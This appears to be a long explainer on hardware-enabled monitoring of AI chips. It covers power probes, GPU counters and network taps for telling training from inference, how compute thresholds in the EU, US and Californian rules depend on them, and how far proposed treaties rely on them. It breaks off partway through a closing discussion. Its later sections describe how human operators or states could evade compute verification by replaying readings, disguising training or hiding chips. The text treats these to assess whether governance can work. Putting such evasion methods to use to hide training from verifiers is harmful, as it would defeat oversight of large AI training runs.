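# Hardware-enabled monitoring of AI chips, and whether it can withstand evasion by developers

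## What is hardware-enabled monitoring of AI chips?

Hardware-enabled monitoring uses devices in, on or near AI chips to let an outside party learn what the chips are doing. A chip's workload is the job it is running, which may be training a new AI model, running a finished one for customers, or something unrelated to AI, such as a physics simulation. Regulators care most about training because most existing and proposed rules apply to it.

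AI chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). Engineers first designed them to draw images, which requires many simple calculations at once, and AI requires the same kind of arithmetic. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) describes GPUs as the default platform for both training and inference, which means running a finished model to produce outputs. Because GPUs can do both jobs, a regulator who knows that a company owns ten thousand of them still does not know which job they are doing.

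Data centres connect these chips in large numbers. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of its Llama 3 language models, describes a cluster of about 24,000 NVIDIA H100 GPUs in one building, with eight GPUs in each server and two servers in each rack. Each H100, a 2022 design, can draw 700 watts.

Governments have focused on computing power, or "compute", partly because the other ingredients of AI are hard to control, since anyone can copy a dataset, an algorithm or a finished model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists three distinctive properties of compute. Large-scale training needs a physical facility that uses a lot of electricity. Governments can keep advanced chips from a buyer. And floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary additions and multiplications that a chip performs, are a countable proxy for a model's capability. The manufacture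 of advanced chips is also concentrated, so rules need to be enforced in only a few places, though Ansari expects that concentration to weaken.

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A United States executive order, in force from October 2023 until January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. Ansari observes that in both cases the authorities relied on developers' self-reported figures, with no independent technical check.

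### One step of training

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training adjusts the parameters repeatedly, and each adjustment is one training step. On a large cluster, a step runs as follows.

1. In the forward pass, the chips run a batch of tokens through the model and compare its predictions with the text that actually came next.
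2. In the backward pass, they work back through the model's layers and calculate, for each parameter, how a small change would have altered the error. The results are called gradients.
3. The chips exchange results. Groups of chips have worked on different shares of the batch, so they must combine their gradients.
4. In the optimizer update, the chips use the combined gradients to change the parameters, and the next step begins with the altered model.

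The backward pass takes about twice the computation of the forward pass, because at each layer the chips need gradients both for the parameters and for the layer's inputs, and each of those costs about as much as the original calculation. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) calls this 1:2 ratio standard for transformers, the design behind today's language models. A forward pass needs about two operations per parameter for each token (one multiplication, one addition), so a full step needs about six. That gives the usual estimate of a training run's size:

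training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the same rule but counts only the parameters active for a given token, since some models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time. For the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, the rule gives about 2.4 trillion operations per token. Chu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Llama 3 Training with Efficient Parallelism Strategies*, put the whole training run at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which implies about 15.6 trillion tokens.

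No single chip can hold such a model. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the parameters of a 70-billion-parameter model alone take up 140 gigabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. Meta's engineers therefore split the work in four ways at once: by batch, by text sequence, by groups of layers, and within each layer. All four require chips to pass data to one another. Splitting a layer requires the fastest links, so engineers usually keep its slices inside one server.

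Each part of a training step leaves a physical trace. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) found that the optimizer update most clearly distinguishes training in a GPU's power draw. They attribute the update's quieter signal to memory, because the chip is probably waiting for data more than calculating. On a large cluster, the exchange of gradients also shows in the power draw, since thousands of chips finish calculating and wait together. Meta reported power swings on the order of tens of megawatts when its GPUs paused or resumed together.

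How often the cycle repeats depends on the run. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) treats about once a second as typical. The published Llama 3 figures suggest a slower cycle of about six seconds, which is how long 16,384 GPUs, each performing 400 trillion operations a second, would take to process a batch of 16 million tokens. A detector designed to find a one-second cycle would have to search lower frequencies to detect a run like that.

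### How inference differs

Inference uses only the forward pass, so there are no gradients to exchange and the parameters don't change. Fine-tuning changes the parameters by training a finished model further on a smaller body of data, so it counts as training.

A language model handles a request in two phases. In prefill, the chips read the whole prompt. They process its tokens in parallel, so this phase is short, takes a lot of computation and draws a lot of power. In decode, the model generates its answer one token at a time, and the chip fetches the model's parameters from memory again for each token. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, decode for a single request performs about one operation per byte fetched. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second but fetch only 3.35 trillion bytes, or nearly 300 operations per byte, so a chip that served one user at a time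 would spend almost all of its time waiting for data.

Operators avoid that waste by serving many users together, and the software adds and drops requests at every decoding step. Kimpson and colleagues therefore represent decode as irregular noise, without the regular pattern of training. The irregularity follows from how serving software schedules its work, but they chose the size of the fluctuations themselves rather than measuring it in a working data centre.

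Total energy use is an imperfect way to distinguish training from inference. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, argue that training uses three times as much energy as inference for the same number of tokens, and that no developer can avoid this while still updating the parameters. The ratio is sound as a rough rule, but a verifier with a power reading does not know how many tokens the chip processed, and an inference service can do as much arithmetic as a training run by processing three times as many tokens. The verifier therefore needs to consider the pattern of the readings over time as well as their total.

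### The parties, and where a verifier can look

Three roles recur in this field. The operator controls the chips and their software, and is often the AI developer itself. A cloud tenant is a developer who rents chips. The verifier is the regulator, treaty body or cloud provider that wants to know what the chips are doing. Rahman and Tajdari distinguish tenants from operators by what each can alter. A tenant controls its own programs, but not the hardware, the host machine's operating system, or the hypervisor (the software that shares one machine among several customers). An operator controls all of the software and decides which job runs where and when.

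A cloud provider verifies its tenants, but it is also an operator that a government needs to verify. Data about a rented chip is more reliable for the provider than for the government, because the provider can collect it from a part of the machine that the tenant cannot reach, whereas a government that asks the provider for the same data receives it through the provider's own software.

One way to monitor AI chips is to read the counters built into them. Rahman and Tajdari sampled nine of these on NVIDIA GPUs once a second: how busy the processor and the memory were, how much memory was in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and traffic to and from the rest of the server. A classifier using these readings, which expose no model, code or data, distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. But whoever runs the host software controls the readings, and Gargiulo and Kulp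 warn that an operator could invent values or replay a recording of permitted work.

A sensor on the chip's power supply does not rely on that software. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the cables feeding a single H200, a close relative of the H100 with more memory, and took ten million samples a second. The probe measures only current, while the counters measure nine quantities, but it samples often enough to show the separate phases of a training step. The verifier owns the probe and controls how it is read, but needs physical access to the machine and probably a lasting presence on the site.

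Farther from the chip, a power meter on a rack or on the building's supply measures the combined draw of all the equipment downstream. Kimpson and colleagues expect a realistic meter of this kind to take around ten readings a second, a million times fewer than the probe, from a signal that the power equipment has already smoothed. A verifier could clamp such a meter onto an input cable in an existing data centre and seal it against tampering, so that the operator could change the readings only by changing the load.

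The links between machines carry the most informative signal, because the data passing over them is part of the work itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes network taps, which record this traffic so that a verifier can compare it with what the operator said it would run. Both sides would vet the devices beforehand. Kimpson and colleagues, who include Baker, trust taps less, and class them with the channels that depend on the operator's own hardware or staff. A tap's usefulness depends on who builds it, who seals it, and where it sits. A tap on the cables between servers would miss the traffic that chips exchange inside a server. Baker and colleagues expect the strongest versions to need redesigned hardware next to the chip.

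### Four questions that monitoring may answer

"Verifying compute" can mean any of four tasks, though writers on AI governance often treat it as one. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists three of them as separate research problems: verifying a chip's location, classifying workloads and verifying workloads. The fourth is measuring the quantity of compute.

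A register of chip owners and a check on location can reveal that someone has smuggled a chip abroad or moved it out of a declared data centre. But as Rahman and Tajdari point out, a regulator who knows where every chip is must still find out what the chips are doing.

Knowing only whether chips are training a model can provide very little information, because even a perfect training detector would flag a small run and a frontier developer's run alike. For example, *Deep Ignorance* (2025) documents a training run of about five days on 128 H100s. The run's reported speed and chip-hours imply roughly 3 × 10^22 FLOP, about one three-thousandth of the former US reporting threshold.

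Applying a compute threshold requires knowing how much computation went into a model, added up over all the chips and weeks involved. Electricity use gives a rough estimate. A tamper-resistant meter on the chip that counted operations would be more accurate, but Ansari classes this as still needing research and development. Even honest parties could disagree about the total because they may count different operations. For instance, the *Beam Model Technical Report* leaves out operations that the chips repeat to save memory, as well as part of the model's internal arithmetic that comes to about 2%, while a meter on the chip would count every operation.

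A verifier can check whether a chip ran only what its operator declared by starting from a list of permitted work and looking for departures from it. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), the verifier has the operator's declaration, earlier recordings of permitted workloads on the same hardware, and a new trace of the chip's supply current from a probe the operator cannot touch. The verifier needs honest reference recordings, but doesn't have to know what every possible kind of training looks like. The experimenters tested what happens when an operator corrupts those recordings. Baker and colleagues add that the verifier must also be confident that there are no hidden data centres, which no sensor on a known chip can establish.

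Checking compliance with a rule against unreported training above 10^26 FLOP requires all four. A verifier cannot do this fully if it can recognise training but not measure it, or can measure it only on the chips it knows about.

### The size of a 10^26 FLOP run

How long a verifier has to notice a run depends on the speed of the chips. Suppose each chip delivers an effective 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, that is, 400 trillion useful operations. Then

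10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours.

Spread over 30,000 chips, that is about 2,300 hours, or 96 days.

The assumed speed matches what Meta reported for training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. NVIDIA gives the H100's peak as 989 trillion operations a second in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in training, so the example assumes that the chips reach about 40% of their peak. (The figure of 1,979 trillion on NVIDIA's product page applies to a special mode in which the chip skips some of the zeros in the data.) The example also assumes that the run never stops. Meta's run was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, although useful training still filled more than 90% of the time. If a tenth of the time were lost, the run in the example would take 107 days instead of 96.

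The answer varies a good deal with the chip and software. The B300 and GB200 in the table below belong to a newer NVIDIA generation. The GB200's peak comes from *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026). The GB200's 40% utilisation is an assumption carried over from the worked example, while the other three rows are based on reported runs.

| Chip and source of the figure | Share of peak reached | Trillion FLOP per second per chip | Chip-hours for 10^26 FLOP | Days on 30,000 chips |
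|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | about 40% | 400 | 69 million | 96 |
| H100, *Deep Ignorance* | 56% | 558 | 50 million | 69 |
| B300, *Beam Model Technical Report* | 21% | about 470 | 59 million | 82 |
| GB200, peak from *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* | 40% (assumed) | 1,000 | 28 million | 39 |

The 56% comes from the small run on 128 chips. A developer should not expect the same share with 30,000 chips, which spend more of their time waiting for one another. The low share in the Beam report illustrates that a newer chip does not shorten a run in proportion to its advertised speed.

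By any of these figures, a run of 10^26 FLOP occupies tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months. At full power, 30,000 H100s draw 21 megawatts, excluding cooling. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to activity on about this scale, with thousands of chips running for several months. The European threshold is 10^25 FLOP, which 30,000 H100s would pass in under ten days.

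## Which governance proposals depend on knowing what a chip is doing?

The compute thresholds in current laws don't require monitoring. A developer estimates how much computation a model took, from the parameter and token counts or from chip-hours, and uses that estimate to determine whether the law applies. Researchers have proposed ways for others to check, ranging from duties on cloud providers to an international ban on large training runs. If outsiders could not tell training from other work, some of these proposals would lose their purpose and others would be barely affected.

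### Threshold laws rely on the developer's figures

US Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, the results of their safety tests, and how they protected the model's parameters from theft. While the order was in force, *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) suggested that cloud providers could verify these reports.

The order also required owners to report the location of any cluster above a cutoff of 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit peak. A cluster of 30,000 H100s would fall below that cutoff but could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in about three months.

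The US government came closest to requiring anyone to examine workloads in early 2024, when the Department of Commerce proposed rules for American cloud providers. Providers would have had to identify their foreign customers, determine whether any were running a training job with particular technical properties, and report large runs. The proposal did not cover domestic customers. It was meant to implement the executive order, which President Trump rescinded a year later.

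Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose a systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing this threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model and classify it on its own initiative, so it has some means of challenging a figure it doubts. But the Act does not require anyone to monitor the chips during training.

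California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Their developers must publish information about the models and report serious safety incidents to the state, and those with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties. Developers determine for themselves whether they are covered. The law protects employees who report dangers, which gives the state an indirect check on what companies disclose. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same threshold and also relies on developers to assess themselves.

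None of these laws requires workload monitoring, and no other law in force in October 2026 appears to. Self-reporting may work tolerably well for a company that intends to sell its model, because its staff, investors and customers will have some idea of the model's size. It is much less effective against a developer who wants to keep a run secret, and Heim and colleagues expect the incentives to hide or distort results to grow.

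### What a cloud provider could check

Heim and colleagues want cloud providers to act as banks do in preventing money laundering. Providers would keep records of their largest customers, verify what those customers told the government, and in some cases cut off a customer who broke the rules. In this proposal, the party that might try to evade monitoring is the cloud customer.

Providers already hold much of the necessary data. Their billing systems record how many chips each customer rented and for how long, and customers can hardly falsify these records. Many providers also collect data on power use and network traffic to maintain their clusters. Heim and colleagues propose using these data for what they call compute accounting (estimating how much computation a customer used) and workload classification (judging what kind of job the customer ran).

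Compute accounting is useful even when the provider doesn't know what the customer ran, because the customer's total compute is an upper limit on the size of any single job. For example, 30,000 H100s running at their full 16-bit speed would need 39 days to perform 10^26 operations. If a customer rented that many for a month, the provider could tell from the bill alone that the customer had not completed a 16-bit run of that size. For rentals of 39 days or more, the bill is not enough to tell, because a company running a popular chatbot may rent the same chips for the same time as a company training a new model.

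The provider would then need to classify the work. Heim and colleagues sketch a process in which the provider first lists which of its hardware configurations could train a frontier model efficiently. It records examples of different workloads on each, then uses them to set thresholds or train a classifier. Large customers declare what they intend to run, and the provider investigates when its readings don't match the declaration.

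Earlier researchers had reached about 95% accuracy in telling AI workloads apart, but Heim and colleagues doubted that this would carry over to commercial data centres. The earlier researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware and with more uniform software than a cloud provider would see. Even a 5% error rate could be too high if every false alarm meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Heim and colleagues also expected classification to become harder once customers tried to disguise their work or split it among several providers.

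The proposal is weakest where the provider and the developer are the same company or close partners. For example, Google trains models in its own data centres, and in 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic had close financial ties to the companies supplying their computing power. Heim and colleagues warn that a provider and developer this close have unusually strong reasons to collude on false reports, because both gain from rapid progress. The researchers suggest whistleblower schemes and direct inspections by the regulator.

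Without workload classification, a provider could still tell the government which customers had enough computing power to cross a threshold. The list would be short enough for a regulator to question everyone on it. But the provider could not say which of those customers had trained a model.

### Checking a developer who owns the chips

A developer with its own data centre has no outside cloud provider to check it, and a government may be helping it. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a scheme for this case. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) He assumes the developer is willing to break the rules, but only if it can still appear to comply. The rules might limit the size of a training run. They might also cover the training data, the methods used, or the finished model's performance on tests of dangerous skills.

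The scheme works as follows.

1. At random moments, built-in software called firmware briefly freezes a chip and copies the part of the model held in its memory. The developer keeps the copy, while the chip or a trusted server keeps a hash, which is a short fingerprint of it. If the timing were predictable, the developer could load a fake model just before each copy.
2. The developer also keeps a record of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
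3. Inspectors choose chips at random. They check the serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the fingerprints.
4. For each fingerprint, the developer produces the matching training record. The two sides then test whether the training described there would really have produced those parameters, without repeating the whole run.
5. Authorities track new chips from the factory onwards, so that the developer cannot train on chips missing from the inspectors' list.

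Shavit calculated how many chips the inspectors would need to examine. He counted only copies made after a run had passed the legal limit, so his guarantee applies to runs of at least twice that size. Suppose the limit is 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP, and a developer with 100,000 H100s exceeds it by the same amount again over a year. At full speed, the excess would occupy about 4,000 chips, or 4% of the total. If each chip makes a copy every ten days on average, about 95% of those 4,000 will have made at least one within a month. A randomly chosen chip therefore has about a 3.8% chance of exposing the run. The number of inspections, n, needed for a 90% chance of catching it is given by

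(1 − 0.038)^n = 0.1, so n ≈ 60.

Sixty inspections a year is very few for a company with 100,000 chips. The number rises quickly as the limit falls, because a smaller run uses fewer chips. If the limit were the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, inspectors would have to inspect about 24,000 of the 100,000 chips each year. For a worldwide limit of about 10^25 FLOP, Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors could cover ten million chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency employed 280 inspectors in 2021. There are now more chips than he assumed. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count of 20.2 million, which would roughly double the number of inspectors needed if the chips were as fast as Shavit assumed.

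The scheme identifies a training run by the parameters it leaves in memory, so it does not need to recognise training from a power reading. But it still needs a rule for which chips must keep these records. AI chips also run climate models and other scientific programs, which have no parameters to copy, and Shavit found no straightforward way for a chip to tell such a job from training. He concluded that some chips must be exempt until someone finds one. The guarantee would then cover only the chips that the developer agreed to submit, and the developer could train on the others. He suggested that all chips might save copies of their memory and code for inspectors to sort out later, but left this as an open problem.

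Baker and colleagues have the wider aim of letting states verify rules about models, data and code. One such rule could require developers, before releasing a new model widely, to test whether it would help someone build weapons of mass destruction. For declared work, the verifier must establish that the models and their outputs came from the process the developer described and have the required properties. The verifier must also account for all the computing done in known data centres and rule out hidden ones.

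A verifier could check a known data centre for secret training runs without recognising training directly. It would rerun parts of the declared jobs to check them, add up the computation they needed, and compare the total with what the data centre could have performed. If the declared work used all the capacity, none would be left for a secret run. But errors in this accounting could hide one. In a data centre with 30,000 H100s, an error of 5% would hide the work of 1,500 chips. If each chip performed 400 trillion useful operations per second, those 1,500 could perform about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, which is above the European threshold but well below the Californian one.

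Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: security features built into chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They argue that each layer could verify compliance alone if fully developed. But they expect that evaders could get around the hardware layers until there is substantial further research, and they say it is unclear how effective the three layers that rely on people would be. If the hardware could not identify workloads, states would still have whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. These might expose a project with hundreds of staff, but they would provide much less assurance about a small team.

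### Banning large training runs while allowing inference

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit, have drafted a treaty that depends heavily on telling training from inference (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). The United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require on-site American and Chinese inspectors to approve runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Additional training of existing models would be capped at 10^23 FLOP. People could keep using existing models, so chips could still run inference.

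Possible evaders include companies and governments, and each government would suspect the other of running a secret project. Any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility. Inspectors there could use cameras, power and network measurements, features built into the chips, and reruns of declared work. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuous physical access at first, because chip owners could probably bypass remote monitoring on current hardware.

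These limits are hard to monitor. At the speed assumed above, 30,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 23 hours. An operator could instead set aside 300 of them, 1% of the total, and finish in 96 days while the rest served customers. The same 300 chips would reach the limit on additional training in less than ten days. Baker and colleagues designed their methods to detect much larger activity, so the methods might not catch these violations even if they worked as intended. Random inspection would also be harder. By Shavit's formula, enforcing a limit of 10^24 FLOP on a developer with 100,000 H100s would take about 7,600 inspections a year.

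*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says that classifying workloads from measurements such as power use would probably be difficult against a well-resourced state. It says this might become feasible if inspectors also had temporary access to the code, which would give them correctly labelled examples from the same data centre.

As a fallback, the treaty requires owners to switch off their chips if inspectors cannot get sufficient assurance that the chips are complying, and inspectors must verify that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on this fallback when they treat control of declared facilities as a solvable problem, since cutting the power works even if every form of monitoring fails. Switching off the chips would preserve the ban on training, but it would also end the permitted inference, which Scher and colleagues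 regard as an incentive for countries to join. A government that expected to lose its existing AI services would have less reason to sign, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that reliable monitoring would make adoption more likely.

Another option is to make large training runs impractical by restricting the links between chips, which the draft treaty would allow. Inspectors would then have less need to detect such runs, and would need to check the cabling rather than the software. Restricting links would work because training requires chips to exchange far more data than inference does. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry a chatbot's answers but not the gradients of a large training run.

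Restricting chips to groups of that size would not be enough to enforce the treaty's own limits, though. A group of 128 H100s with no outside connection could perform 10^23 FLOP in a little over three weeks and 10^24 FLOP in about seven and a half months. The groups would have to be smaller, or inspectors would still need to know what the chips inside them were doing.

Scher and colleagues allow inference partly because, in August 2025, they judged that existing models could not contribute much to building superintelligence. If newer models can do substantial AI research, a verifier would need to know what a model was being used for as well as whether the chips were training. Scher and colleagues expect a model's use to be much harder to check.

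### Rules about where chips are and who owns them

Export controls and chip registers can be enforced without knowing what a chip is computing. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to confirm that none leave. A chip could also estimate its position from how long it takes to exchange messages with servers in known places, and Nvidia has developed location software for its customers.

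Limits on ownership can also help enforce a compute threshold. Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s as the largest group allowed outside declared facilities because of how slowly it could train a model. Running in 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed, those chips would take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP, but two years to reach the banned 10^24. Authorities would not need to know what each small owner was running, but they would need to make sure owners did not pool their chips.

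Proposals for international agreements commonly include rules on chip location and ownership. Of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven included a register of chip locations, while only four included devices on or near the chips to verify their activity. Seven also called for on-site inspectors, who could count the chips even if they could not tell what the chips were computing.

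The table ranks the main proposals and laws by how much of each would survive if hardware could not distinguish training from other work.

| Dependence on workload identification | Proposal or rule | What someone must observe | Possible evader | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapses | Scher and colleagues: ban large training runs, allow inference | Whether chips are training, and how much | Governments and companies | A ban enforced by switching chips off, with no inference |
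| Collapses | Shavit: limits on the size, data or methods of training | Parameters in chip memory, training records, chip ownership | A developer with its own chips, perhaps with state help | A chip register, and checks on whatever the developer submits |
| Weakens | Baker and colleagues: rules on models, data and code | Declared work, total computing in known data centres, hidden sites | Governments | Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence |
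| Weakens | Heim and colleagues: checks by cloud providers | Customer identity, amount of computing, type of work | Cloud tenants, or providers that build AI themselves | A list of large customers and an upper limit on each one's computing |
| Weakens | Executive Order 14110 (rescinded), EU AI Act, SB 53, RAISE Act (from 2027) | The developer's own estimate of training compute | Developers | The same legal duties, but no workload data to check the estimate against |
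| Needs only location or ownership | Limit on the size of undeclared clusters | How many chips each owner has, and whether they are connected | Owners who pool chips | The whole rule |
| Needs only location or ownership | Export controls and chip registers | Where chips are and who owns them | Smugglers and owners of hidden data centres | The whole rule |

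## When does evasion make a monitoring scheme unworkable?

Rahman and Tajdari write that if developers can defeat the monitoring, the governance schemes that depend on it are "unworkable". The reasoning behind that claim runs as follows:

1. A rule on training binds only those developers whose training the verifier can recognise.
2. The developers with the most to gain from breaking the rule have the most reason to hide their training.
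3. Hiding it costs them little compared with what they gain.
4. Therefore the rule constrains only developers who would have complied anyway.

The premise about motive is plausible. Scher and Thiergart expect that without restrictions the largest runs would take place in a few large data centres, whereas under a ban a violator would probably train covertly and might spread the work over many sites. A monitor's record with honest developers is therefore a poor guide to its performance against a violator. The premise that a verifier either sees training or doesn't is less clearly true, because a developer who faces an even chance of discovery may behave differently from one who faces none. The cost of hiding training depends on who is hiding it and how.

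### Three routes, three kinds of evader

An evader can falsify the reading, disguise the work, or put the work where nobody looks.

An evader who falsifies the reading gives the verifier numbers that don't describe what the chip did, such as a recording of permitted work. The evader loses almost no computing power, because the training still runs at full speed.

An evader can disguise the work by changing the training so that its readings, though genuine, resemble those of permitted work. This usually wastes computing power, and updating the parameters still uses energy.

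The remaining way to evade monitoring is to train on chips that the verifier has exempted or doesn't know about. A cloud customer can similarly split a training run among several providers, so that none of them sees the whole run. Rahman and Tajdari point out that providers could detect this only if each could recognise the training on its own machines.

Nuclear inspectors face the same evasion routes. The safeguards glossary of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) lists ways a state might conceal nuclear material, including tampering with surveillance equipment, falsifying records, and replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies. Its example of a path to weapons material ends with plutonium processing at an undeclared location.

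Which routes are open depends on what the evader controls.

| Evader | What it controls | Falsify the reading | Disguise the work | Put the work elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud tenant | Its own programs | Hard, if the provider collects readings beyond the tenant's reach | Possible | Can rent from several providers |
| Data-centre operator | All the software, the schedule, and access to the machines | Possible, unless secure hardware or the verifier's own sensor prevents it | Possible, and the operator can mix training with real customers' work | Can leave chips off its declaration |
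| State | Operators, the law, inspectors' access, perhaps chip suppliers | Possible, perhaps through flaws planted in the hardware | Possible, using several companies' chips | Can build secret data centres and protect them from scrutiny |

A state has an advantage partly because it can coordinate others. Shavit worries that a government could make several companies each contribute a small share of their chips to one run, so that an inspector who audited a single company would probably miss it. He proposes treating all the companies as one large owner and inspecting many more chips. Better statistics would not help in the extreme case that Rahman and Tajdari imagine, where a developer infiltrates the regulator, replaces its detector with a compromised version and tampers with the monitored hardware.

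A scheme may therefore work against a tenant but fail against a state, so calling it unworkable is incomplete without saying who the evader is.

### Can a monitor that misses some training still be useful?

One reply to the argument is that imperfect detection can deter. Suppose a developer would gain G from a secret run and lose L if the verifier discovered it in time to stop it. With a chance p of discovery, the developer expects to gain (1 − p) × G and to lose p × L. Cheating stops paying when

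p > G ÷ (G + L).

In a hypothetical case where the penalty for evasion equals the gain, a chance of discovery above 50% is enough to deter a developer. If the gain is nine times the penalty, the chance must exceed 90%. Deterrence depends on the developer's own estimate of that chance, so a monitor may deter developers who overestimate it but not those who have tested the monitor privately.

If the verifier discovers the run only after it has finished, the developer keeps the gain even when it is penalized, because, as Shavit notes, the parameters of a finished model can spread undetected. Cheating then leaves the developer worse off only if the probability of detection times the penalty (p × L) is greater than the gain (G). No detection rate is high enough if the penalty is smaller than the gain, and a government that expects a lasting military advantage from a model may judge every available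 penalty to be smaller. Shavit also thinks that chips that report their own activity remotely might deter most developers, but not a well-resourced one with unlimited physical access to the chips.

Deterrence is also a weak defence where one undetected run can do the harm. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten developers each attempt a secret run and the verifier has a 90% chance of stopping each one. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. A regulator who wants most developers to submit their models for safety tests could accept a 10% miss rate, but that rate is too high for a treaty meant to ensure that nobody ever builds a particular kind of system, unless the treaty also keeps the number of attempts very small.

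Another reply is that evasion slows the evader down. A disguise that halves a chip's useful output doubles the length of the run, so 10^26 FLOP on 30,000 H100s would take 192 days instead of 96. Using 60,000 chips would keep the run to 96 days. At $2 per H100-hour, a price Baker and colleagues assume in one of their estimates, the extra 69 million chip-hours would cost about $140 million. That would stop a small company but probably not a government.

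The delay may still be useful. Baker and colleagues think that no verification scheme can prevent runs of a given size indefinitely, because chips and algorithms keep improving. They see its purpose as overseeing the newest systems, so that others can understand them and prepare defences before the same capabilities spread. Three extra months would help if people used them for that work.

But an evader who cannot wait may prefer to train a smaller model. Shavit observes that a model's error falls at best logarithmically as computing power grows, and infers that missing a violation of less than twice the legal limit may have limited consequences. By the same reasoning, an evader who loses half its computing power to disguise may end up with a model that is only slightly worse. Only disguise slows training, so an evader who instead forges the readings or uses hidden chips can train at full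 speed.

Penalties, inspections and whistleblowers add risks for evaders that don't depend on the monitor. Suppose each member of a secret project independently has a 1% chance of reporting it within a year. The chance that somebody reports it is over 99% with 500 staff and about 18% with 20. These numbers are invented, and independence is a generous assumption. Baker and colleagues say that how well whistleblowing works depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. A state that selects people for loyalty and threatens anyone who talks reduces everyone's chance of reporting at once.

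Inspections work better against forgery than against disguised training. According to Shavit, most attacks on a chip's hardware require physical damage that would be nearly impossible to hide from a later inspection. Disguised training causes no such damage, so an inspector would need a record of what the chip did.

Another argument for monitoring is that it lets countries show they are complying. In the early 1980s, the IAEA described the chief value of nuclear safeguards as evidence that a country is keeping its promises, and deterrence as secondary. Two rival governments might each prefer to obey a limit on AI training if the other does, and monitoring could give them the confidence to do so, even if neither ever planned to cheat.

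Evasion undermines this use too, because a clean record is evidence of compliance only if a violator would have been unlikely to produce one. Suppose a government initially thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival is cheating, and the monitor never raises false alarms. If the monitor would miss 10% of violations, a clean record lowers that estimate to about 2%. If it would miss 90%, the estimate falls only to about 18%, so an honest country can do little to prove its honesty through the monitor.

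Rahman and Tajdari's claim is about right if "defeat" means that a particular evader can reliably fool the monitor for long enough to finish a run, without sacrificing more than it is willing to. The claim is too strong if a disguise that only sometimes works also counts as defeat.

### Four conditions for a workable scheme

The readings must be trustworthy. If the operator can alter the data a detector receives, a detection rate that researchers measured on genuine readings no longer applies. Rahman and Tajdari state that their results depend on hardware that protects the readings from the operator. This condition comes before the others because analysis cannot recover a signal that never reached the verifier.

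The verifier must also detect enough over the length of a run. Detectors usually judge readings in windows, which are short stretches of time, while a verifier wants to catch a run that lasts for weeks. If a monitor catches a share q of training windows and its misses are independent, the chance that it misses all n windows in a run is

(1 − q)^n.

If its misses are independent, a monitor that catches half of all windows would miss 20 in a row about once in a million times. But if its misses are fully correlated, so that a disguise that works once works every time, it would miss half of all runs.

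Real evaders would fall somewhere between these extremes, probably nearer the bad one, since a developer who finds a disguise that works will keep using it. Suppose one run in ten has a disguise that fools the detector completely, while the detector catches half the windows in the other nine, independently. The verifier will miss about 10% of runs however long it watches, though a different kind of sensor might help. A detection rate of 90% per window could therefore mean that the monitor misses a tenth of the windows in every run, which is harmless, or that it misses every window in one run in ten.

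False alarms must be few enough to investigate. Suppose there are 10,000 sites, of which ten are breaking the rule, and a monitor that catches 90% of violators and wrongly flags 1% of innocent sites. It will flag nine violators and about 100 innocent sites, so only about 8% of its alarms are true. (The numbers are again invented.)

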